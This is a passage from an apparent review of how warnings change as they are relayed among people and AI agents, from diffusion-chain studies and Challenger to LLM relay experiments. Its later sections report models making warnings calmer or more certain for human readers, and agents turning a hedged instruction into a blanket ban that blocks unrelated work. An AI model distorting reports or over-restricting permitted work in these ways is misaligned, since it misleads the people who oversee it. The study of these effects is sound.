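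The researchers compared two collections of texts, so their results don't show what a journalist did with a particular release. Journalists also interview doctors and critics, and reporting a real disagreement between experts is not a distortion. The researchers assumed that the releases informed people adequately, without exaggerating or playing down the risk. If authorities had played down doubts about the vaccine, some of what the researchers counted as amplification was a correction.

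Newspapers elsewhere were more restrained. Hallin, Briggs and colleagues (2020) found that, in covering H1N1, papers in Argentina, the United States and Venezuela followed the authorities' efforts to engage the public while containing alarm. How much conflict news coverage shows also varies by country. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* cites research that found that American coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarising and that Chinese print media rarely depicted experts in conflict.

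### Selective reporting on COVID-19

Irish journalists covering COVID-19 research changed the message mainly by choosing what to report, and they largely did not misrepresent the findings. *Irish Media Coverage of COVID-19 Evidence-Based Research Reports From One National Agency* (Sharp, Forde and colleagues, 2021) examined 488 broadcast, print and online items about nine reports that Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority had publicised in four press releases between April and July 2020.

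The second release, on diagnostic tests, featured in 33 items. The third featured in 214. It reported that children did not appear to be spreading the virus much, but the agency also wrote that the evidence was limited. Politicians and the public tended to be more enthusiastic about good news like this than medical experts were. A journalist who left out the caveat about the evidence would have made the message more reassuring than the original.

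In the fourth release, the agency itself put the bad news first, under a headline that COVID-19 had caused a 13% increase in deaths between March and June. Further down, the agency explained that this increase was well below the official count of 1,709 COVID-19 deaths, and that fewer people than expected had died in the last four weeks. Anyone who repeated only the headline, even word for word, would have left out both reassuring statements.

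The finding that the coverage was mostly accurate calls for some caution, because one researcher coded all the items, though they discussed the coding with a colleague, and some of the team worked for the agency.

Journalists may also have little alarm to add if the source is already trying to frighten people. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Gesser-Edelsburg, Hijazi and Cohen, 2022) found that Israeli television news presented COVID-19 vaccination much as the health ministry did, including the ministry's appeals to fear. However, the researchers chose news reports partly for citing illness and death figures while urging people to get vaccinated, which probably made the news look more like the ministry's campaign than it was.

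Journalists also choose which hazards to cover, whereas in a diffusion chain the experimenter makes that choice. Gesser-Edelsburg and colleagues cite a count of American media reports from 2003. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people but generated more than 100,000 reports. Smoking and physical inactivity, which caused more than a million deaths, received far less coverage.

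### Keeping quiet about bad news

A frightening story can attract readers, but telling someone bad news about their own life or work is usually unpleasant. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called people's reluctance to deliver such news the MUM effect. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* explains that the name stands for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out several reasons people might hold back bad news: the recipient's earlier behaviour, any working relationship between the two people, the messenger's own connection with the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. Any remaining reluctance would then have to come from the news being bad.

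A later field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), used strangers who would probably never meet the recipient. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card contained good or bad news for the recipient, and the news was either important or trivial. People who found a card could choose to do nothing, unlike participants in a diffusion chain. In every city except Madrid, people returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important.

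Fear of blame may not be the only reason people are reluctant to deliver bad news. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people had good or bad news to deliver face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to deliver bad news than good news, whichever channel the recipient had used to contact them. Their reluctance was more consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient than with a wish to make a good impression.

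People are more willing to tell bad news to an uninvolved third party than to the person it affects, which helps to reconcile the MUM effect with the chain experiments. Someone who tells a stranger that nuclear power is dangerous is not criticising the stranger's work, but an engineer who tells a manager that a rocket is dangerous may be criticising the manager's work.

### The risk of losing a space shuttle

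The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

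The higher figure was based partly on the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

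Estimates for the main engines alone show that the engineers also disagreed with one another.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers' estimate was about 330 times lower than the Marshall engineers' but only 10 times lower than Rocketdyne's. Feynman made his own rough calculation from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so that meant a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the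 faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed.

Feynman (1987) later described in a lecture how he had asked three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said he was 100% confident, and finally settled on a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The appendix gives the Marshall engineers' figure as 1 in 300, so the figure differs even between Feynman's own accounts.

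The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of losing a shuttle were separate opinions. Feynman did not trace the first figure changing into the second as it passed up the hierarchy. He suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves a warning that failed to reach managers.

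### How a warning became a reassurance

The history of the booster rockets better shows how a warning changed. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and hot gas had eroded them on several flights before Challenger's last. The rings were not meant to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. But before that last flight, officials noted that the erosion on an earlier flight was only a third of the ring's radius deep, while a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

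Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and calling the bridge three times as strong as necessary. The officials had kept the measurement but reversed its meaning, turning what the diffusion chain studies would call a negative statement into a positive one.

Feynman also found a contradiction in a NASA summary of the seal problem. Its first recommendation described the lack of a good secondary seal as "most critical", but a later one said that analysis showed it was safe to continue flying. The analysis was a computer model of erosion. According to Feynman's appendix, the model fitted its own data so loosely that erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. A manager who read only the recommendations would not have learned this.

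Senior managers told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that they had known nothing about the problem with the seals, but engineers had been writing letters with phrases such as "HELP!" and "RED ALERT!". Feynman had learned about the scorched seals in a briefing before he reached Washington. By his account, his own report was also held up. The commission's executive officer told him that everyone had seen it, but other commissioners had not, and it was eventually published as an appendix.

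In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports that the leader of the mission management team never learned of three requests for satellite images of the damaged shuttle. Emails showed that several engineers had wanted the images. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the accident board's finding that, before both disasters, people had not voiced concerns and had left information out of briefings.

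The loss of two shuttles is hard to reconcile with a risk of 1 in 100,000, but it does not show how often NASA toned down warnings. Investigators study an organisation after a disaster, when they know which warnings mattered. They rarely examine cases where a warning reached senior managers, who then postponed a launch, or where managers ignored a warning and nothing went wrong. There is also no similar agency without a hierarchy to compare NASA with.

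Hindsight also makes the engineers' warnings look more precise than they were. Feynman heard that the people who worked on the main engines crossed their fingers at every launch. When they saw Challenger explode, they were all sure that the engines were to blame, but all three had worked perfectly.

### Why warnings weaken on the way up

A participant in a diffusion chain faces no consequences for passing on an alarming message, but an engineer's manager may judge the engineer for doing so. Even a correct warning will usually look like a false alarm. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the shuttle will return safely 99 times out of 100. Each safe return makes the person who gave the warning look less credible, although it provides very little evidence about whether the estimate was right.

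The person who receives the warning may also have to do something expensive about it, such as postponing a launch. Players in the evacuation game said they needed more persuasion to leave than to send a danger signal. A senior executive at Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, told a manager there to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". The manager then changed his mind about launching, although the evidence about the seals had not changed.

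Perlstein (2026), in *Making sense of risk together*, found that Dutch adults preferred to discuss risks with family and friends rather than with colleagues. They often started these conversations to express frustration or get support, and seldom to look for information. Perlstein's review of earlier research suggests that talking about a risk tends to make worried people more worried, while people with little concern stay calm. If the same happens in an organisation, a group of unworried managers may reassure one another.

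Reports also have to get shorter as they move up a hierarchy, because a senior manager cannot read everything the engineers write. Suppose a warning must pass through four managers, and each has an 80% chance of including it in the next summary. It reaches the top about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the second manager leaves it out, the third and fourth cannot put it back unless they hear about it some other way.

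Shortening alone does not make a message calmer, though, since the triclosan conversations became more negative as they shrank. Managers probably choose what to keep based on what the next manager wants to know. When asked whether the shuttle can fly, they can give "safe to continue" as a complete answer and easily cut the doubts about the erosion model. The same pressure for brevity should favour the warning when they are asked which fault is most likely to destroy the shuttle.

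Feynman found a much better system in the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Because the testers' job was to find errors, they had little reason to hold back bad news. Engineers and managers communicated well, and Feynman saw no sign that they were gradually lowering their standards. But managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, which they considered expensive and unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

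## What happens when language models pass messages along

Language models now do some of the summarising that journalists and managers used to do, and researchers have tested them in diffusion chains much like those used with people. In 2023, a model kept threats and other bad news better than the rest of a text. In 2026, a newer model toned down strong emotions, and when it rewrote anxious messages for a human reader, more than half came out mainly hopeful. The 2023 experiment tracked which facts survived, while the 2026 one rated the feelings a text expressed, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

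### ChatGPT and the human stories

Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it to shorten a story and said it could omit some information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same instruction, and then the summary of that summary. For most of the experiments, they ran five of these three-step chains.

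In the story about the girl flying to Australia, ChatGPT kept more of the bad events than the good ones, as people had done. The difference averaged about 12 percentage points. ChatGPT also gave most of the ambiguous events a bad meaning.

ChatGPT favoured threats much more strongly. In Blaine and Boyer's product descriptions, it kept threats, such as the risk of a sprained ankle, about 52 percentage points more often than the other statements. It kept harmless drawbacks only 7 points more often than neutral statements. This experiment had a slightly different set-up and apparently ran for five steps, like the human version. As before, ChatGPT may have kept the threats because they were the most useful facts for a friend thinking of buying the product.

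Most of the changes happened in the first summary, and later summaries largely repeated it, so a single summary was enough to produce the bias. In the human chains about nuclear power and additives, by contrast, the more negative messages appeared from position 5 onwards.

The five chains are weaker evidence than they might seem, because ChatGPT gave similar answers each time it received the same request, which made the chains close to repeats of one another. The result about good and bad events on the flight also depends on a single story. If the bad events mattered more to that story's plot, any good summary would have kept them.

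Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the bias to the training text, which contains a lot of what people like to pass on because people wrote it. They thought later models would probably still favour threats, because developers were unlikely to see this preference as harmful.

### Where the tone of a text settles

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran much longer chains to look for points where the text settles. They took 20 human-written texts, such as news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, and passed each through 50 steps, five times with each of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. In each chain, the model had to either rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it.

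One program estimated each version's toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. Another scored its positivity from −1 to 1, using a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers then fitted a straight line to find the resting point, much as one can with Jagiello and Hills's regression, but this line predicted the fiftieth version's score directly from the original's.

Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. The effect on positivity depended on the instruction. When the models rephrased, the mix of cheerful and gloomy texts still looked much the same after 50 steps. The two freer instructions pulled texts more strongly towards a stable level of positivity, about 0.3 higher on the scale than the level for rephrasing.

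One of the starting texts was a furious message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the message was calmer, but the writer was still ending the friendship over the insults. Fifty continuations instead turned it into a tribute to a dead friend's "laughter and light". If warnings change in the same way, an agent that rephrases a warning will preserve its unpleasant content longer than one that uses it to write a new text.

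The models also differed. The resting point for positivity was about 0.45 lower with the smaller Llama 3 model than with GPT-4o mini. With both Llama models, the texts ended up in two groups, one more positive than the other, so a single resting point cannot describe them. This looks a little like the simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which messages drifted to opposite extremes. When two different models took turns in a chain, the resting point was often, but not always, between the two models' own resting points.

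Testing a model on one step may not show how it behaves over a long chain. When the models wrote new texts inspired by the previous ones, Mistral 7B's were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

### What survived a hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100 chains of 100 steps from each starting text, all with one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous message and an instruction to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After the last relay, the model rewrote the message for a human reader.

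One starting text was an invented news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. On average, 8.8 of its 26 facts survived (34%), and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the message was fairly stable. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one step. The human-facing step restored almost nothing that had been lost.

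In the original article, a councilman who had voted against the plan argued that the timetable was unrealistic and the budget likely to increase. He pointed to an earlier parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The final version that Ghafouri and Ferrara later showed to readers omits both the councilman and the parks project. In it, the renovation "faces significant risks", including a "high probability" of delays and possible overruns of up to 40%. This presents one opponent's argument as a forecast and uses a different project's overrun as the upper limit for this one. These distortions make the message more alarming, even though its tone is calm.

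Ghafouri and Ferrara say that the chains compressed the article and did not replace lost facts with new material. But in another of their examples, the chain added several details. The original was a short, flat post about moving to Seattle for a new job. In the final version, the writer was in the "Immersion" phase of joining the company and needed housing close to the light rail line, neither of which was in the original. The date 15 March had also changed from the writer's last day at the old job to the first day at the new one.

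To test how an argument about danger would fare alongside others, the researchers used a text containing four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. They counted how many of eight key terms from each argument remained after 100 steps. The argument about physical safety kept 28% of its terms when passed along alone and 29% when passed along with the others. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% when passed along alone but 15% when passed along with the others.

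The argument for free speech, on the other side of the debate, also did better in competition than alone (27% against 18%), so the result does not mean that the model favoured arguments about danger. Another language model had rated both safety and free speech as more persuasive than the two arguments that did worse in competition. A familiar, convincing warning may therefore survive in a crowded briefing while a valid but less obvious one disappears. In a similar text about housing, an argument about carbon emissions fell from 34% to 14% when it competed with better-known concerns.

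The relayed messages also contained more instructions. In a text about data privacy, expressions such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13% to 3.08% of the text. According to the original, every approach involves trade-offs, but only 59% of the final messages mentioned any. Outright advocacy increased little. If a warning changed in the same way, readers might learn what to prioritise but not the drawbacks of the precautions.

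### Certainty moved towards the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten had settled near 4.4. The most hedged texts gained up to 1.8 points, and the most confident lost up to 2.6.

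Texts with similar certainty can still disagree. The chains moved two texts about sweeteners, one hedged and one very confident, towards moderate certainty but left readers with quite different impressions. The hedged original called any connection between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical" and mentioned only "scattered observations", without concluding that sweeteners fail. In its final version, "recent research" suggests that sweeteners may not work as well as many people hope, because people eat more later in the day. The final version of the confident text says that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight.

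Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a more one-sided change in text closer to a health warning. They asked five models from different developers to paraphrase sentences from scientific findings and chest X-ray reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. The effect grew when the models paraphrased the X-ray sentences repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of those sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

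In one case, a radiologist wrote that a chronic lung disease was one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed. In its paraphrase, Qwen3, a small open model, attributed the finding to the disease without qualification. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat the patient for a disease they do not have.

These results are compatible with models shifting sentences towards a middle level of certainty. Scientists and radiologists usually write cautiously, so their sentences may start below that level, and the shift would then mostly make them sound more certain. The researchers had also selected half of the X-ray sentences because they contained expressions of uncertainty such as "suggests". Testing the same models on deliberately exaggerated sentences would show whether they also tone down overconfidence.

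Here too, the instruction affected the result. Claude changed the level of certainty 48% of the time when it paraphrased a scientific finding and 75% of the time when it rewrote the finding as newspaper copy. Different prompts reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them. Belem and colleagues used another language model to judge certainty and checked its judgements against those of 129 people. The people often disagreed about which of two texts was more certain, but the model was closer to the group's average than a typical individual was.

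Stating a warning with more certainty can make it more or less alarming. Changing "may cause cancer" to "causes cancer" makes it more frightening, while changing "is probably safe" to "is safe" makes it more reassuring. Both changes raise a certainty score, so the score alone can't show whether the warning became more alarming.

### Emotion and the human-facing step

Ghafouri and Ferrara studied emotion using social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. The emotional intensity of the most excited post, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The final version that readers saw named the emotions but hardly expressed them, describing "the user" as feeling "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety".

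The researchers then wrote five posts, each conveying a different emotion, and had a language model identify the main emotion in later versions. The table shows how often that emotion matched the original.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 relays | Still the main emotion after the human-facing step |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
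| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxious texts stayed anxious through a hundred relays between AI agents, but usually lost their anxiety when a model rewrote them once for a person. After that rewrite, 55% of the anxious texts were mainly hopeful, as were 37% of the angry ones. If models did the same to warnings, a warning could stay alarming through a long chain of agents and then lose its alarm in the version a person reads.

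The size of the change is uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the anxious texts moved from 2.55 to 5.14 in the human-facing step in one table, but the other gives 2.05 for the same texts before that step. The figures for disgust also differ, at 4.93 and 4.09. The anxious texts became more positive on either figure.

The model that judged the posts had to choose one of five emotions, and "neutral" was not an option. A bland message with a trace of worry would probably count as anxious, and one that mentioned a new job without any worry might count as hopeful. The percentages do not measure how strongly a message expressed its main emotion.

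The anxious writer feared failure and loneliness but had accepted a job offer, so a model can make that post hopeful by writing about a fresh start. A message saying that a town's drinking water contains lead would give a model less good news to emphasize, unless it added reassurance that was not in the original.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that models give people positive messages because developers try to make them helpful, but they did not test this. The model was told to share "the important parts" with another agent but to "share it" with a human reader, so the two instructions differed in wording as well as recipient. A better test would use the same wording for both. The researchers could also have applied the human-facing instruction directly to the original posts, to find out whether the hundred relays affected the result.

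In the earlier experiment with more and less excited posts, the human-facing step slightly increased the posts' emotional intensity. The loss of anxiety and anger may therefore reflect a preference for positive emotions more than a general preference for calm ones.

### What human readers gained and lost

For each topic, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original or a version that had been through the whole chain, including the human-facing step. The table shows some of the differences.

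| What readers did or rated | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the library article answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Credibility of the hedged sweetener text (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Credibility of the confident sweetener text (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Fairness of the campus text to both sides (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Importance of physical safety on campus (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.43 |
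| Genuineness of the excited post (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Only 1% of people who read the shortened library article identified the councilman who had objected, and only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create, because their version contained neither fact. They noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less informative, but their support for the renovation was not significantly different.

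The gain in credibility is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sober rewriting of the originals would have seemed more credible. One original hedged nearly every claim, and the other called its conclusion an "irrefutable fact". Researchers would need to start with a text that a competent journalist or scientist might write to test whether relaying makes ordinary texts more credible.

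Readers considered safety more important after reading the relayed campus text, although it only listed physical safety as one of four "pillars" to balance, alongside free expression, educational value and institutional reputation. It left out the original's arguments about safety, which were that earlier events had led to violence and that universities have limited security. Perhaps readers fell back on their own worries when the text no longer gave them reasons for either side. Readers of the relayed text were also less confident in their opinions, though no more opposed to hosting the speaker.

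Readers of each topic apparently saw only one of the hundred final versions that the chains produced for each text, so an unusual example could have affected the results a lot. The final versions had also been through both the relays and the human-facing step, so the ratings cannot show which made the difference.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Most of the apparent conflict may arise because the 2023 study counted threats and the 2026 study measured emotion. A summary can keep every threat while removing every sign of fear. Acerbi and Stubbersfield would have counted "The strap can sprain your ankle" as a surviving threat, despite its flat tone. The final library article was also unemotional, but it still contained the risks of delay and overspending. Coding the 2026 messages for threats and rating the 2023 summaries for emotion would show how much disagreement remains.

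Of the possible explanations, the task has the most direct evidence. Perez and colleagues found that freer instructions led to more positive texts. They also tried five wordings of each instruction with the smaller Llama 3 model, and the wording made little difference. The task therefore seems to matter more than its exact phrasing. But ChatGPT in 2023 and Gemini in 2026 both had to select part of a text, so their tasks were more alike than rephrasing and continuing are.

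*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes another test of instructions, in which chains of 15 agents passed along 20 texts. Some agents had to relay a message "as accurately as possible", some simply had to relay it, and others had to relay it as inaccurately as possible. The researchers measured how close each message stayed to the original in meaning. This helps show whether asking for accuracy works, but a message can stay close in meaning while becoming more or less alarming.

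The model could also matter, since even models from about the same period settled at different levels of positivity. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used only ChatGPT, and Ghafouri and Ferrara used only Gemini. The texts and instructions also differed, so nobody can attribute the contrast to three years of progress in language models.

Training to be helpful is a weaker explanation for the whole difference, because OpenAI had already trained the 2023 version of ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after training to follow instructions, and found no very significant change in the level of positivity at which the chains settled. But no step in their chains involved writing for a person, so this training could still have taught models to make messages for people more positive without much changing how they treat messages from other agents.

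The choice of texts may have contributed too. They covered good and bad events on a flight, dangerous running shoes and a new job in Seattle, which have little in common with one another or with a report about a reactor. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of chains of language models used translation or social content instead of facts needed for a task. Of the texts in these three studies, the one about running shoes comes closest to describing a hazard, and the model strongly favoured the threats in it.

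### Human and model resting points

Language models can keep a message stable for much longer than people did in the experiments. If a message lost 20% of its information at each retelling, as in the later triclosan conversations, only about 1% would be left after 20 retellings (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). The library article, which models passed along, still had roughly a third of its facts after about 20 steps and lost little after that. One reason is that a model has the text of the previous message, while the people in the triclosan chains had to speak from memory.

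Models can also preserve tone for longer than people do. According to the regression from the dread study, eight retellings by people would remove about 99% of an initial difference in the negativity share between two messages. When models rephrased texts, differences in positivity were still clearly visible after 50 steps. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because positivity is scored from the words in a text and the negativity share is based on counts of good and bad statements. The people were also free to write what they liked, so their task may be closer to those in which models did change the tone.

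When people pass a warning along, its resting point depends on how worried and knowledgeable they are, which an organisation can't easily change. The resting point in a chain of language models is easier to change because it depends on the model and the instruction, which the person setting up the chain can choose. But a bad choice can affect every message in the same way, whereas a human chain is more likely to include someone who knows better.

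None of these experiments measured the negativity share of a hazard message, so it is unclear whether a chain of models would end up above or below the 0.80 calculated for a less informed group of people. Researchers could test this by giving models the balanced articles about nuclear power that Jagiello and Hills used and coding the models' messages by the same rules. They should code the last message between agents separately from the version written for a person, since those two may differ more than any two messages within the chain.

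## Warnings and risk assessments among AI agents in a hierarchy

When a person gives an AI agent a large task, the agent often divides it among other agents. A worker agent that finds a hazard reports it to a supervising agent, which may report to another supervisor before anything reaches the person. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), agents in the coding tool Claude Code can delegate work through three layers, and by default up to twenty can run at once.

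Such systems shorten messages on purpose. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework in which a worker agent sifts through material and returns only the essential information. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal AI assistants, the supervising agent receives a worker's result but not the reasoning behind it. This lets a supervisor oversee more work, but it leaves the worker to decide whether a doubt is essential enough to mention.

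Agents pass limits and judgements about risk down the hierarchy in the same way. A person might say that nothing should put customers' data at risk, and the agents in between have to turn this into instructions for each worker. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling such systems, points out that a worker may lack the information to apply a limit. If the limit depends on how much risk a client accepts, an agent that knows only how to operate one tool cannot tell when it is about to break the limit. Limits also accumulate, so a worker three layers down might have to check twelve of them before each action. *SARC* proposes that the lowest agent with enough information should make the check.

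### One warning, three predictions

The earlier experiments suggest that a warning could become more alarming on its way up the hierarchy, as the messages about nuclear power did. This may happen among AI agents too, because language models learned from text that people wrote, and in 2023 ChatGPT favoured information about threats much as people do.

The warning could instead become calmer. In the 2026 chains, most anxious posts stayed anxious until the model rewrote them for a human reader. If the same is true of warnings, most of the calming would happen in the last message, the only one the person reads.

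Capable agents may instead mostly copy what they receive. The facts would then survive, but so would any early mistake, because the agents further up would have no reason to doubt it.

The table illustrates these predictions with an invented warning about an update to a company's database. The warning passes through four levels of agents, and the last agent writes for the person in charge.

| Written by | If warnings grow | If warnings become calmer | If agents copy, after an early error |
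|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The update has a 2% chance of causing data loss. Only accounts opened before 2020 are at risk. One test passed and two were inconclusive. | the same | the same |
| Team supervisor | The update could cause data loss in older accounts. Two of three tests were inconclusive. | There is a small risk of data loss in older accounts. One test passed, and two need repeating. | The update has a **0.2%** chance of causing data loss. Only accounts opened before 2020 are at risk. One test passed and two were inconclusive. |
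| Department supervisor | The update could cause data loss. Two of three tests did not pass. | There is a small risk to some older accounts. Testing continues. | the same as the team supervisor's |
| Head agent, to the person | The update is likely to cause data loss. It failed most of its tests. | The update is on track and tests look good so far. The team is keeping an eye on a few older accounts. | the same as the team supervisor's |

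No step in the first two columns requires an agent to invent much. "Two of three tests did not pass" is literally true, since an inconclusive test is not a pass, but the next agent can easily read it as two failures. "Tests look good so far" relies on the one test that passed. The inconclusive tests allow both readings, like the ambiguous events in the story about the flight.

Under the coding rules of the diffusion chain studies, the worker's message has one negative statement (the chance of data loss), two positive ones (the limit to older accounts and the passed test) and one neutral one, so its negativity share is 0.33. The share rises to 1 in the first column, falls to 0 in the second and stays at 0.33 in the third, although the risk stated in the third is ten times too low. Anyone monitoring these agents would therefore have to check the numbers as well as the tone.

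A number's meaning can also change when the number itself is passed on correctly. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a system may keep a measure of uncertainty but lose track of what it applies to. Here, an agent could repeat the 2% without saying that it referred only to older accounts.

The same warning could change in more than one of these ways. It could become more alarming as agents pass it along, and the head agent could then report it to the person as good news.

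### A doubt that becomes an order

Suppose the person has read an accurate version of the warning and sends back a tentative opinion. This example is invented too.

| Written by | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Person | I'm inclined to leave the older accounts out for now, unless the repeated tests come back clean. |
| Head agent | Leave the older accounts out until we have repeated the tests. |
| Department supervisor | Do not update the older accounts. |
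| Team supervisor, to the worker | Never make changes to accounts opened before 2020. |

The worker may now refuse to install an unrelated security fix on those accounts, even though the person never intended to block it. If the agents had softened the instruction, the worker might have received "Take care with the older accounts" and gone ahead with the update. If they had copied it, the worker would know that clean test results should lift the restriction.

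There is some evidence that agents choose the firmer version when two accounts conflict. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents built on ten models in a sales process where they kept customer records, summarised deals and wrote emails. In 50 runs, the customer record and the summary disagreed. The agent that had to combine them moved towards the more committal version 41 times and the less committal one nine times, and never flagged the contradiction. But of the 96 runs that showed signs of drift, later steps stopped 60 before the customer saw anything, most often when the email reached the agent acting as the sales representative.

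A firm order can then be hard to undo. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents trade shares, with instructions to put protecting the user's money ahead of following the user's initial strategy. In some runs that strategy was never to sell, and in others it relied on a takeover that later news ruled out. The agents abandoned the strategy early in only one of 12 runs. In some others they changed course late, after an unmistakable event such as a market crash. Because the user gave the strategy as a firm instruction, the experiment doesn't test whether agents would turn a hedged opinion into an order.

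The worker could ask what the order was for. Huang and colleagues sent agents ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with another, to test whether they would ask. A model working alone always asked what the user meant, but it never asked when it had to plan the trip or prepare a trade for other agents to carry out. The agents below it never asked either, in the scenarios where the researchers tested them. The prompts did not mention asking for clarification, so a simple instruction might help. The Claude Code handbook advises users to tell each agent when to stop and report uncertainty.

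### Copying a warning and summarising it

Four studies come closest to testing what would happen to a warning passed among AI agents, although none measured alarm or severity. They show that how much of a message survives depends a lot on what the agents are asked to do with it.

Capable agents can copy information very accurately when told to pass on everything. *Faithful, Not Corrective* used short work briefs on software migration, incident response, and logistics. Each brief contained 12 facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and passed through six agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97% of the facts survived in every message format tested. All of them survived when the instructions also said to convey every fact and keep numbers and names unchanged. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format.

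The invented warning has four facts: the 2%, the limit to older accounts, the passed test and the two inconclusive ones. If agents lost facts independently at these rates, all four would survive six relays about 90% of the time with the larger model (0.973⁴ ≈ 0.90) and between 14% and 45% of the time with the smaller one. A company that uses a cheap model for one level of its hierarchy may lose part of a warning there, and better models further up cannot recover it from the message alone.

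When the smaller model used a form with fixed headings, such as "constraints" and "prohibitions", it lost more facts at the first step than it did with ordinary prose, but far fewer afterwards. But filling in a form can replace thinking about its contents. In *EAIR*, the agents with the most detailed records sent the most emails, drifted the most and consulted the approver least. *EAIR* suggests that these agents may have filled in the fields instead of actually checking.

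The copying experiment also tested whether an early error would persist. After the third relay, the experimenter replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Depending on the format, the wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of chains, and correct names survived about as often. The error did no detectable damage to the other facts. But it was hard to correct, because agents could not have worked out the right name from the brief. The experimenter ran this test only with the smaller model. A more capable one might notice an error that contradicts something else in the message, such as a 0.2% risk next to a test log that implies 2%.

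Messages lost much more information in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains than in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, although their model was not weak. They asked it to share the important parts, while the agents in *Faithful, Not Corrective* had to pass on the complete brief. Hierarchies like the one in *Orchestral AI* ask workers for only essential information, so Ghafouri and Ferrara's result may be the better guide to what would happen to a warning there.

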